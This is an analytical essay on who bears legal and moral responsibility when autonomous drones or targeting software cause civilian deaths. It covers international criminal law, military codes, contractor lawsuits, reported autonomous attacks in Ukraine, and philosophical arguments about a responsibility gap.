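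An honest mistake is usually a complete defence. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if the person therefore lacked the required state of mind. Heller gives the example of a soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance, genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank. The soldier is not guilty even if the belief was grossly negligent. A court may doubt that a very unreasonable belief was genuine, but it must acquit if it thinks the belief might have been genuine.

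The defence doesn't protect someone who chose an unlawful target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, since the operators selected a category of target, not a victim. Perhaps nobody did. But if the petrol station had no military use, its tanks were civilian objects, and deliberately attacking them may have been a war crime whether or not anyone died.

If a decision-support system instead proposes the bus as a target and a captain approves the attack, she means to destroy that particular vehicle, so there's no doubt about who chose it. She can still say that she honestly believed it was a lorry, and the software's label supports that claim. But investigators can check what was on her screen and for how long. If the image plainly showed passengers at the windows, she will have trouble persuading a court that she believed the label.

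Heller's central argument is that accidents and honest mistakes already go unpunished when soldiers make them, so critics who say autonomous weapons create an accountability gap must show that the gap would be larger than it is now. This is a good reply to the claim that the law works for humans and fails only for machines. However, a soldier who fires on a bus may turn out to have been malicious or reckless, and investigators can question him. If a drone replaces the soldier, the people left to question were further away and usually knew less. Some killings that would have led to a conviction would then lead to none, although there may also be fewer such killings, since a drone doesn't shoot out of anger.

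### Command responsibility

A commander who orders a war crime is guilty of ordering it. Command responsibility covers something else, the failure to prevent or punish crimes by forces under the commander's control. To convict the colonel under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor would need to prove that:

- he was a military commander, or effectively acting as one, with effective control over the forces involved
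- those forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction
- the crime resulted from his failure to control them properly
- he knew, or "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", that they were committing or about to commit it
- he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent it, stop it or report it for investigation.

The colonel clearly commands the lieutenant. He also controls the drone in the ordinary sense, but Heller reports that nearly all scholars deny that a machine can be a subordinate under the doctrine of command responsibility. The exceptions he names are Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, who have argued that autonomous cyber weapons could act with mens rea. The majority view seems right, because the doctrine assumes that subordinates can commit crimes and that a commander can discipline them or hand them over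 to prosecutors, neither of which makes sense for a drone.

The case against the colonel fails on the second element. The lieutenant didn't know the drone would hit a bus when he launched it, so he committed no crime, and the colonel had none to prevent or punish. The colonel's own carelessness, however serious, can't substitute for a crime by the lieutenant.

Suppose that the lieutenant did commit a crime by deliberately sending the drone after the bus. The prosecutor must then show what the colonel knew or should have known. Malik and colleagues warn against arguing that a commander who knows what a system *can* do should have known what it *would* do. In its *Blaškić* judgment, the ICTY's appeals chamber rejected negligence as a basis for command responsibility and required information that put the commander on notice of offences. Knowing of "any kind of risk, however low" was not enough.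 The ICTY's statute used the words "had reason to know", while Article 28 uses the broader "should have known", so the ICC could convict a commander whom the ICTY would have acquitted. But even at the ICC, the colonel's knowledge has to concern crimes by his forces. A report that the software confuses buses with lorries concerns accidents, so it would not alert him to the lieutenant's intentions.

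Another difficulty is that the colonel approved the flight before 6 a.m., more than two hours before the drone attacked at 8:20. Malik and colleagues point out that such a delay lets a commander disclaim knowledge of what the system did, and that a system acting at machine speed may give no warning before the harm occurs. But a longer interval can also help the prosecution. If another officer told the colonel at 7 a.m. that the lieutenant had talked about hitting the bus, the colonel had 80 minutes to act. He could not have recalled the drone through the jamming, but a court would ask whether he could have stopped the attack another way, such as by warning the bus company.

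The duty to punish doesn't depend on timing. Once the colonel learns what the lieutenant did, he must use whatever powers he has to investigate or refer the case to prosecutors. What counts as enough is hard to predict. The ICC's appeals judges acquitted Bemba in 2018, partly because they thought the trial judges were wrong about which measures a commander far from his troops could realistically take.

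Critics also worry that so many people work on an autonomous weapon that prosecutors won't be able to identify the culprit. Heller replies that command responsibility doesn't require them to. In the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, the ICTY held that it was enough to show that the perpetrators were in a unit under the commander's control. This solves the problem when prosecutors can't tell who in a unit is guilty, but not when every member made an honest mistake.

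### Duties before the attack

The rules on precautions fit the bus case better than criminal law because they apply to the choices people made before the launch. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military. They must also choose means and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, given factors such as the time and information available. Most of these duties are also customary law.

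For an autonomous weapon, most of this work has to happen before launch. The colonel could have checked bus timetables and recent images of the road, excluded the road from the search area, or sent the drone at 2 a.m., when no buses run. If these steps were practicable and he took none, the state probably breached Article 57, even though no one committed a crime. The enemy was also known to jam radio links, so he probably couldn't have recalled the drone to cancel the attack. That gave him more reason to be careful beforehand.

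Drake notes in *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the US Defense Department's law of war manual similarly places these duties on persons, not weapons, even when a weapon can select and attack targets. An officer therefore can't answer a charge of inadequate precautions by saying that verification was left to the drone.

Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that, for decision-support systems, the duty to verify must include checking the reliability of the software and its data. Commanders may rely on intelligence from others, but they must assess its reliability, and it's hard to see why a software recommendation should be an exception. Since each officer can't be expected to audit the code before every strike, the duty more plausibly requires the armed forces to test the system, tell officers about its typical errors and keep its data current.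 Officers can then concentrate on doubtful entries, such as a building nobody has checked for years.

Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must also determine, before anyone uses it, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer would ask, among other things, whether anyone can direct the drone at a specific military target. The answer depends on the setting, since software that works well in an empty desert may be unlawful to use on a road with regular bus services. A good review would therefore set conditions for the drone's use, such as limits on traffic or light, and the colonel would have to follow them.

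Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and few do. Malik and colleagues say that no state has disclosed a review of an AI-driven cyber tool. It's unclear when an update to the recognition software makes the drone a new weapon that needs another review. Lawyers still debate whether decision-support software that only proposes targets is a "means or method of warfare". If it isn't, the state must still take precautions in each attack but has no duty under Article 36 to review the software first.

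### Offences in military codes

Military codes can punish conduct that falls well short of a war crime. Under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, a person is guilty of dereliction if they had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. If someone dies, more serious charges are possible. Involuntary manslaughter can be based on culpable negligence, meaning a serious disregard for the foreseeable consequences to others, and negligent homicide can be based on a lack of ordinary care. British service law also makes it an offence to perform a duty negligently.

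If the American code applied to the colonel, the main question would be what his duties were. If the drone's manual required planners to check for civilian traffic and he skipped the check, that would look like dereliction, and the prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that he expected anyone to die. If no order or manual required the check, he could reply that he did everything he had been told to do. An armed force that leaves the rules for using a weapon vague therefore makes it harder to punish its officers for careless use, whether or not it means to.

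These offences exist, but prosecutions over mistakes in combat are rare. On October 3, 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. According to Drake, the crew had left early without a list of protected buildings, and the coordinates led them to an empty field, so they picked out a similar-looking building by eye. Protocol required senior officials to check the new location against their own list, but they confirmed it without doing so. The military investigation found that the attack was unintentional and not a war crime, and 16 people received administrative punishments. None faced a criminal trial, although the failure to check the list looks like the kind of neglect that Article 92 covers.

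Administrative measures can be severe, since a reprimand or loss of command can end a career. But the public usually learns little about them, and the victims' families have no say in them.

### Developers and contractors

Suppose an engineer at the software company knew but didn't tell the army that the program confused buses with lorries. Heller uses a similar case, in which a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones. He argues that the officer who launched it would be innocent, but that a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime. He adds that the more people are involved, the more likely it is that at least one of them knew enough to be guilty.

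The case against the engineer is weaker than Heller suggests. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person is liable for aiding a crime only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and the engineer didn't want anyone to attack a bus. Customary law generally requires only knowledge, but there must still be a crime to aid, and the officers committed none. A prosecutor might argue instead that the engineer committed the crime through innocent people, which Article 25 allows. That would require proof that the engineer had the required intent, and keeping quiet about a defect rarely proves it. Company managers could in theory be liable as civilian superiors, but only if they knew of crimes by their employees or consciously disregarded clear information about them. The ICC can't try the company itself, because it has jurisdiction only over natural persons.

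A civil suit looks more promising because it doesn't require criminal intent, but it faces obstacles, which are clearest in the litigation over Flight 655. Relatives of some of the victims sued the US government for negligence and the makers of the ship's Aegis combat system for design defects. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court accepted that courts can hear claims for damages over military operations, even from enemy civilians, but it dismissed the whole case.

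The claim against the government failed because of sovereign immunity, the rule that people can't sue the government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows suits over many kinds of negligence, but not over combatant activities in time of war. The Ninth Circuit held that this exception covered the undeclared naval conflict with Iran. It reasoned that Congress didn't want troops to hesitate in combat for fear of lawsuits. The court also saw little sense in compensating a few victims of negligence when war deliberately harms so many innocent people, and it doubted that many Americans would want to punish troops for defending themselves.

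On this reasoning, the exception depends on the kind of activity, not on how carefully the crew acted or whether the missile was "smart". It would therefore cover an American drone that chose its own target just as it covered the captain of the *Vincennes*. Regardless of who or what fired, the state must answer under the law of state responsibility, but the US government is immune in an American court.

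The Aegis manufacturers had no sovereign immunity of their own, but the Ninth Circuit protected them too. It held that neither the government nor its contractors owed a duty of care to the people the military directs force against. Letting the families sue the manufacturers would have created a duty that Congress meant to exclude.

The U.S. Supreme Court weakened this protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). The case concerned a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan by a man who worked for a military contractor. Winston Hencely, a soldier permanently disabled by the blast, sued the contractor for failing to supervise the bomber. The justices held, by six votes to three, that federal law does not block such a suit when the military neither ordered nor authorised the contractor's conduct. A contractor is protected only if the suit in substance challenges the military's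 own decision.

For the drone, this makes the purchase contract important. The U.S. Supreme Court restated a test from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a military helicopter. Federal law blocks a claim over a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers. If the US Army had specified the drone's range and warhead but left the recognition software to the company, the company would struggle to argue that the Army's decisions led the software to confuse buses with lorries. Hiding bad test results from the Army would also weaken the company's defence. Protection would be weaker still for standard commercial software, since the ruling generally excludes stock products from the *Boyle* defence.

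The bus passengers' families could still lose. Hencely was an American soldier suing over a contractor's lax supervision, while they would be foreign civilians suing over an attack. The majority opinion doesn't mention *Koohi*, so a lower court could still hold that a weapons manufacturer owes no duty of care to people in a combat zone. The families would also need evidence about the software, much of which may be classified. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent gives another reason to expect resistance, warning that contractors would defend themselves by blaming the military, which would bring commanders and sensitive documents into court.

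The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court's decision also overturned the tests used by other appeals courts, including those in the District of Columbia and the Third Circuit. It says Congress could leave the courts to develop the law, give contractors immunity by statute, or limit protection to contractors following specific government directions.

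### Which states accept which rules and courts

Every state is party to the 1949 Geneva Conventions. More than 170 have also joined Additional Protocol I, including Russia, China, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan or Turkey. States outside the Protocol must still follow the parts of it that are customary law, such as the basic duty to verify targets. The duty to review new weapons is less clearly customary law, although the United States conducts reviews under its own policy.

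About 125 states have joined the ICC, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Iran and Turkey have not. The court can still try their nationals for crimes on a member's territory, which is why it can investigate Russian attacks in Ukraine. Ukraine joined in 2025, but declared that for seven years it would not accept jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals. The court would have no jurisdiction over an American strike in Iran unless Iran accepted it or the UN Security Council referred the case, and the United States could veto a referral. Fewer than half of all states accept the ICJ's general jurisdiction, many of them with exceptions, and the United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s.

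| Actor | Legal route | What a claimant or prosecutor must prove | Main obstacle | Available forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that launched the drone | State responsibility | An act of its armed forces that broke a rule, such as the duty to take precautions | A reasonable mistake may break no rule, and the state may refuse to go to court | Negotiation, a claims commission, or the ICJ if both states accept it |
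| Officer who planned or launched the attack | War crime | Intent to hit civilians or knowledge that it would happen; recklessness in some courts | Honest mistake | National courts, courts martial, or the ICC where it has jurisdiction |
| Officer who approved a target that software proposed | War crime | Intent to attack this vehicle, knowing that it was civilian | The software's label supports a claim of honest mistake | National courts, courts martial, or the ICC where it has jurisdiction |
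| Commander | Command responsibility | A crime by subordinates, effective control, actual or constructive knowledge, and a failure to act that contributed to the crime | If every subordinate made an honest mistake, there is no crime | National courts, courts martial, or the ICC where it has jurisdiction |
| Any member of the armed forces | Dereliction or negligent killing under a military code | A duty and a negligent failure to perform it, or a death caused by negligence | Vague duties, and reluctance to prosecute mistakes in combat | Courts martial; administrative discipline needs less proof |
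| Engineer or company manager | Aiding a crime, committing it through others, or superior responsibility | A war crime and the state of mind that the route requires | Knowing about a defect is rarely enough | National courts, or the ICC where it has jurisdiction |
| Manufacturer | Civil suit | A defect or negligence that caused the deaths | Federal law may block the claim, and evidence may be classified | American courts, for an American manufacturer |
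| US government, if its forces launched the drone | Civil suit | Negligence, though proof of it doesn't overcome the immunity | Immunity for combatant activities | Federal courts, which would dismiss the claim; voluntary payment remains possible |

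## If no human chose the target, is anyone responsible?

Someone is usually responsible, because people still decide where an autonomous weapon goes, what it looks for and how long it may search. Philosophers mainly disagree about deaths that nobody intended and that everyone involved took reasonable care to prevent. Two reported attacks in Ukraine show how much people can decide before the software takes over.

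### Two attacks without an operator

On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48, at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times published an investigation in August. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises its findings.

The physical evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts who examined this drone and others like it. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), another summary of the investigation, the drones had cameras but no antennas for receiving an operator's signals. The experts found the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars, inside them. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Its computer was unencrypted, so the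 experts could view the terrain images that could keep it on course. They also examined its code, which they said showed what kinds of targets it had learned to recognise and attack.

Investigators inferred the rest. The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone when it exploded. They don't show that software chose a target, because a drone without a link could fly to programmed coordinates. The code would be the best evidence of that, but the public has only the word of experts from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Still, Ukraine had found similar wreckage before July 6 and says Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. The account is probably right, though nobody outside Ukraine seems to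 have checked the code.

If that account is right, people had decided a great deal before the drone arrived. Operators sent it to a particular petrol station and left it to find something like a propane tank there. Other people had trained it to recognise such tanks, built it without a communications link and armed it. The software chose only which tank to hit. It may not have made even that choice if, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes, the drone failed to fly clear of a building. The deaths may have come from bad flying, with neither an operator nor the software having chosen the victims.

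The tanks at one named station might count as a "specific target group" under the American directive, which would make this a semi-autonomous weapon. That reading is debatable, but it shows that the weapon in the most-discussed autonomous attack so far differs little from a missile that homes in on part of a target someone has chosen.

The evidence for the other, older attack is much weaker. On June 10, 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukrainian forces had used ten autonomous quadcopters against Russian soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier. The claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian account of the New Scientist report, says the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator"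 mode in which they searched an assigned area and attacked whatever the software recognised. The operators saw no video and couldn't intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

Piloted drones later found several dead soldiers and a destroyed lorry. This is weak evidence of who or what killed the soldiers, because no video of the attack exists and piloted drones and artillery were also killing people nearby. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to.

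If the account is accurate, the people who launched the quadcopters chose the area, the time and a rule to attack everything the software recognised there. That was much less specific than naming a petrol station. The soldiers were probably lawful targets, but the rule as Kokhanovskyy described it made no exception for a wounded man or one trying to surrender. He also said a defence ministry ban on full autonomy in the last stage of an attack had prevented wider use. If the ban was in force at the time, whoever authorised the test either had an exemption or broke the rules, and can be held accountable for that decision, whatever the drones hit.

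### Sparrow's argument

Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for what a machine does if they can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that learns while in use changes its own behaviour, so its makers and users may no longer be able to do either. Matthias thought that blaming them would then be unfair, and that there would be nobody else to blame.

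Robert Sparrow applied this idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft whose AI deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The aircraft has not mistaken them for active fighters. It has reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly take responsibility for each death.
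2. The programmer of a fully autonomous weapon isn't responsible for the deaths it chooses to cause.
3. The commander who sends it isn't responsible for them either.
4. The machine can't be responsible.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow bases the first premise on the respect that soldiers owe even to their enemies. He thinks that killing people without caring whether anyone is responsible treats them like vermin.

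He gives two reasons for excusing the programmer. First, if the programmer warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the people who used it anyway took over the responsibility. Second, a weapon that makes its own choices will do things the programmer neither intended nor could predict. He compares blaming the programmer to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

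The commander is harder to excuse, because armies already hold commanders responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for ordinary weapons, which don't choose their targets. He thinks it becomes less fair the more a machine chooses for itself, until commanders are blamed for decisions they didn't make. But the machine can't take the blame either, because punishment requires a recipient who can suffer it.

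Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who can make choices that their commanders don't control but aren't mature enough to be fully responsible for those choices. The comparison shows that he had in mind a machine that acts for reasons and could disobey. Nothing in the reports from Ukraine suggests that the drones there could do either. Most of the objections below therefore apply more strongly to current weapons than to the aircraft he imagined.

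### Responsibility for taking a risk

The case for excusing programmers is weak when their software does what they built it to do. Someone who trains software to recognise propane tanks and connects it to a drone's warhead doesn't need to predict a particular explosion to share responsibility for attacks on propane tanks. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), Michael Robillard argues more generally that software has no reasons of its own, so what looks like a machine's decision is the delayed effect of decisions people made when they designed it.

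This is persuasive for software that stays the same after training. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* contrasts it with continual learning, in which a system keeps updating itself on data from the battlefield. Suppose such a weapon learns from a week of fighting and then starts to mistake civilian cars for military vehicles. The official who certified it approved an earlier version, and the enemy may have deliberately fed it misleading data. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that mistake. The article says that neither attack in Ukraine involved this kind of adaptation, so neither is a clear example of the problem that Matthias described. Even with a weapon that adapts, someone decided to let it keep learning after testing and could have refused to take that risk.

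Responsibility also weakens with distance from the attack. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Nvidia doesn't sell the drone's minicomputer in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets. Nvidia helped cause the deaths in the sense that the drone contained its product. But it makes a general-purpose computer and didn't choose this use, so it is far less responsible than the people who trained the software to find targets. A reseller who knew what the buyer was building would be more responsible than Nvidia.

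In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich says the argument for a responsibility gap wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. A commander who can keep the weapon on the ground has that control, even though he may be unable to determine which vehicle it hits. Himmelreich takes this as a step towards showing that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command.

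Controlling the launch isn't enough to make a commander responsible for a death. If he launches a well-tested weapon into an empty desert and it kills a hiker nobody could have expected to be there, he would be hard to blame, even though he controlled the launch. The commander of a more dangerous mission is responsible because he knew, or could easily have found out, that he was putting people at risk. Similarly, people blame drunk drivers even though they don't choose whom they hit.

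Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that blaming people becomes "highly questionable" once a drone is flying behind enemy lines with no input from a pilot. It may be impossible to verify what the drone saw or attacked, even afterwards. This argument seems to treat two problems as one. Not knowing what a drone saw makes it harder to prove what went wrong, but it doesn't make the people who launched it any less responsible. In Zaporizhzhia, the lack of a link to a pilot appears to have been a design decision. People who build a weapon that nobody can call back, and then send it to a petrol station in a city, can't excuse themselves by saying they couldn't call it back.

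A defender of Sparrow could say that this makes someone responsible for the risk but not for the death. Imagine two officers who launch identical drones over similar roads with the same careless planning. One drone finds nothing, while the other destroys a bus and kills its passengers. If each officer is responsible only for the risk, they are equally guilty and nobody is responsible for the passengers' deaths. But most people hold a drunk driver who kills someone responsible for the death, not just for driving drunk. It is hard to see why a careless officer who launches a drone should be different.

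That reply doesn't work for officers who were careful. If the planning was sound, the risk was low and the target was worth attacking, the officer did nothing wrong in launching the drone, and no earlier fault could make him responsible for the bus. The responsibility gap is most plausible in these cases.

### Does every death need someone to blame?

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think Sparrow's first premise is wrong. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), they compare autonomous weapons with other engineered products, for which society sets a tolerable rate of failure. Engineers can't make a bridge that will never collapse, so they build one to withstand almost anything it is likely to face. If an extraordinary flood destroys it, there may be nobody to blame. By this standard, a manufacturer is at fault if a weapon fails more often than its specification allows, and a commander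 is at fault for using it in conditions it wasn't built for. A death within the agreed limits may be a terrible accident for which nobody is at fault.

Simpson and Müller argue that a weapon that reduces the total number of deaths may still be unacceptable if it distributes risk unfairly. Suppose an army replaces ten soldiers with drones and expects three fewer soldiers and one more villager to die. The total falls by two, but the villagers have taken on a risk that the soldiers used to bear, and they may reasonably object.

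This is a good answer to the claim that every death needs a culprit, since ordinary artillery also kills people in accidents that nobody could fairly be blamed for. The comparison with bridges is weaker on the question of who decides how many mistakes are tolerable. People who cross a bridge benefit from it and can usually vote for the government that regulates it, while people living under a drone in wartime often belong to the other side and have no vote.

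An army also needs to know how often its weapon fails, and rare failures take a lot of testing to find. If testers fly a drone past civilian vehicles 300 times and it never attacks one, the true error rate could still be about 1%. (By a standard rule of thumb, after *n* tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*.) At 1%, 400 similar flights would produce four mistaken attacks on average. That estimate holds only if the tests resembled the places where the army will use the drone. A commander who sends it somewhere very different can't claim that its failure rate is within a tolerable limit, because nobody knows the rate there, and he is responsible for taking that risk.

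### Can an institution fill the gap?

Sparrow's list of candidates also leaves out organisations. Suppose a tester knows the software confuses buses with lorries, and a planner knows that a bus uses a certain road every morning. The tester's report goes to an office the planner has never heard of. Neither did anything very wrong, but their army failed to combine two facts that would have saved the passengers. Isaac Taylor argued in 2021 that groups such as armed forces and defence companies can be morally responsible, even when no member is fully to blame. Marcus Schulzke proposed in 2013 that responsibility for autonomous weapons should be shared along the chain of command, including the senior officers and civilians who decide how others may use them.

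Spreading responsibility across many people risks leaving nobody with enough of it to matter. Burak Oktenli argues this in a 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, which Formosa Deportiva republished. He cites a study by Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, who gives four reasons why autonomous weapons make accountability harder: unsettled law, unpredictable software, the number of people involved, and the difficulty of predicting, when a commander commits to using a system, how it will behave. Oktenli thinks only the last is partly an engineering problem. If he is right, better software alone won't make it clear who should be held responsible.

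Filler claimed in 2026 that any responsibility gap is an institutional choice. The claim has force because institutions can assign responsibility before anything goes wrong, as navies have long done. In June 2017 the American destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. The captain, Commander Bryce Benson, was asleep in his cabin. The Navy relieved him of command and the Navy secretary later censured him, although prosecutors dropped the criminal charges. The Navy held him responsible because he was the captain, whether or not he could have prevented the collision.

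An armed force could do the same with autonomous weapons by making a named officer answer for everything a given drone does. This would settle who has to explain an attack, who might lose a command and whose budget compensation comes from. But a rule can't make someone *deserve* blame. If the officer could not have prevented the attack, the rule makes them one of Elish's moral crumple zones. So Filler's claim seems right about the duty to answer but too strong about blame. If it means only that governments can choose not to use weapons that might leave nobody to blame, it is true, but Sparrow would agree with it.

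*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by mathematics. It claims to prove that, for some groups of people and AI systems, no method of assigning responsibility can satisfy four conditions at once:

- nobody is responsible for an outcome they didn't help to cause
- nobody's responsibility exceeds their ability to predict the outcome
- at least one member of the group bears a meaningful share
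- the shares together account for the whole outcome.

According to the theorem, these conditions conflict once the group's combined autonomy passes a threshold, if the people and the AI systems influence one another in a loop. In a simplified example, a commander could have predicted 30% of what happened and a developer 20%. If neither can be responsible for more than they could predict, together they bear at most half of the responsibility, and no one bears the rest.

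Military command fits these assumptions poorly. When a drone flies without a link, it and its operators can't influence each other until the flight is over, so they don't form a loop. The loop condition fits decision-support systems better, since officers' approvals can affect what the software proposes next, and its proposals affect what the officers approve. The limit on prediction also doesn't match military practice, as Benson's case shows. And responsibility doesn't have to come in shares that add up to 100%. If two officers jointly order the shelling of a market, each is fully responsible. The theorem is therefore a reason not to divide blame into shares, but it doesn't show that armed forces can't hold anyone responsible.

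### Four things that can fail

Some of this disagreement arises because people use "responsibility" to mean several things. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci separate them in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In a *culpability* gap, the kind Sparrow has in mind, nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm. In a *moral accountability* gap, the people involved can't explain to others what they did and why. In a *public accountability* gap, officials don't give such an explanation to a body that can judge them. In an *active responsibility* gap, people don't know their duties to prevent harm, or aren't able or motivated to carry them out.

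Any one of these can fail while the others hold, as in the hypothetical case of the drone that destroys a country bus. Suppose the colonel excluded every road with a scheduled service, but the bus had taken an unannounced detour. He may be blameless, yet he can explain what he did and why. If he ignored the timetable instead, he is clearly to blame, even if no engineer can say why the software labelled the bus a lorry. Or the colonel gives his superiors a full and honest account, but the ministry classifies it, and neither parliament nor the families ever see it. Or everyone is willing to explain afterwards, but nobody had the job of reading the error reports that might have prevented the attack. There was a warning sign of this last failure when Pentagon officials couldn't tell US auditors whether anyone would monitor their systems.

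In Zaporizhzhia, blame is the clearest of the four. If the account of the drone is correct, people chose a petrol station in a city as the target and sent a weapon there that they couldn't stop. They could be blamed for that even if the drone had flown perfectly. The press accounts don't name them, so investigators would still have to identify them, but whether they are to blame doesn't depend on that.

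The explanation is partial and comes mainly from the victims' side. Ukrainian experts could read the computer because the Russian developers had left it unencrypted, and they could have explained much less if the developers had encrypted it. Public accountability failed more completely. The reporting relies on Ukrainian forensic work rather than on any inquiry by the armed force that launched the drone, which knows who approved it and what they expected. If the tests over Zaporizhzhia really had been going on since May, active responsibility failed too, because the developers had about two months to add a way of aborting an attack or to test somewhere without petrol stations and people.

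The gaps in responsibility are different in the Bakhmut test. Its victims were reportedly enemy soldiers, whom the laws of war generally allow an army to kill, so there may be no wrongful harm to blame anyone for. The bigger problem is explaining what happened, because without video nobody can say whether a soldier had his hands up when the drone reached him. The public learned of the test about two years later, from someone in the drone business rather than the government. Active responsibility worked rather better, at least if Kokhanovskyy is right that the ministry's ban stopped wider use. He also said officials were discussing with defence companies whether to relax the ban.

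### Who decides in a swarm?

With several drones, it also matters how they combine their decisions. Oktenli describes three designs for doing this and points out that engineers and commanders settle the design before the drones take off. If the design didn't require a human decision at a given point, a commander can't find one there after the attack.

In one design, a small group attacks only when every member's own threshold for a target has been reached. Oktenli compares this with small Ukrainian drone teams early in the war, and says that accountability was relatively easy to trace because people gave explicit confirmations, which were recorded. That traceability depends on the confirmations rather than the threshold rule, though. If software checks every threshold, the log will contain scores above a limit, and the traceable human choice will be the limit, which someone may have set months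 earlier.

Requiring drones to agree before attacking may reduce mistakes, but by less than it appears. Suppose each of ten drones has a one in ten chance of mistaking a certain lorry for a launcher. If their mistakes are independent and any drone can attack alone, the chance that at least one attacks the lorry is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten must agree, the chance falls to one in ten billion. But ten drones running the same software and looking at the same lorry will tend to make the same mistake. In the worst case they always agree, and the chance is one in ten, the same as for a single drone. A commander who relied on the smaller figure without asking whether the mistakes were independent would bear some responsibility for the result.

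In another design, an operation succeeds if enough drones in the group reach their targets, and planners accept that many won't. Oktenli thinks Ukraine's growing use of coordinated drones is moving in this direction. No single drone's conduct shows whether such an operation was lawful, and the human choice is made at the planning stage. Suppose a commander sends 100 drones, needs 60 to succeed and expects the other 40 to go astray. If each stray drone has a 2% chance of hitting an occupied house, the expected number of such hits is 0.8. Although nobody chose those houses as targets, someone chose to send 100 drones along that route, and an investigator can ask that person what they expected the other 40 to hit.

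In the remaining design, one drone leads and the others follow. Oktenli says analysts have often described Russian long-range strikes this way. Because one drone decides for the group, responsibility is in principle easy to trace to whoever set that drone's parameters. But mistakes also do more damage. If the leader confuses a bus depot with a military vehicle park, or an enemy deceives it, every follower makes the same error. The person who set the parameters can answer for the whole attack only if someone told them what the followers would do and they understood it.

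The drones over Zaporizhzhia don't seem to fit any of the three. If none of them was transmitting, as the investigators believe, they couldn't have combined decisions by radio. They more likely flew side by side with separate instructions, and the human choice can be traced to whoever entered the petrol station as the destination. The published accounts don't say whether the ten quadcopters near Bakhmut shared information with each other. The only human choices those accounts describe are the area, the time and the decision to switch on "Terminator" mode.

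A good record would help an investigator in all of these cases. Oktenli suggests that it could show when the sensors disagreed, what probability the software assigned to its identification, and whether that identification shifted before it settled. But a record can't show that what the sensors detected was real. If an enemy slowly feeds false signals to a swarm, the logs may still look orderly.

The record also has to survive the attack. Small Wars Journal warns that drones with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators had wreckage to examine, partly because some of the drones failed to explode. An army can't count on wreckage surviving, but it can keep a copy of the mission instructions on the ground, with the name of the person who approved them. That copy would show where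 someone sent the drone, what they set it to attack and whether they had any way to stop it, though not what the drone's sensors detected in its last seconds.

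## Who has answered for the Minab school strike?

Nobody has yet answered in public for the American missile strike that killed about 156 people, most of them children, at the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The strike happened on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. Nearly nine months later, the US government still hadn't acknowledged carrying it out, according to *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a dispatch from the Spanish news agency EFE published by ABC Color.

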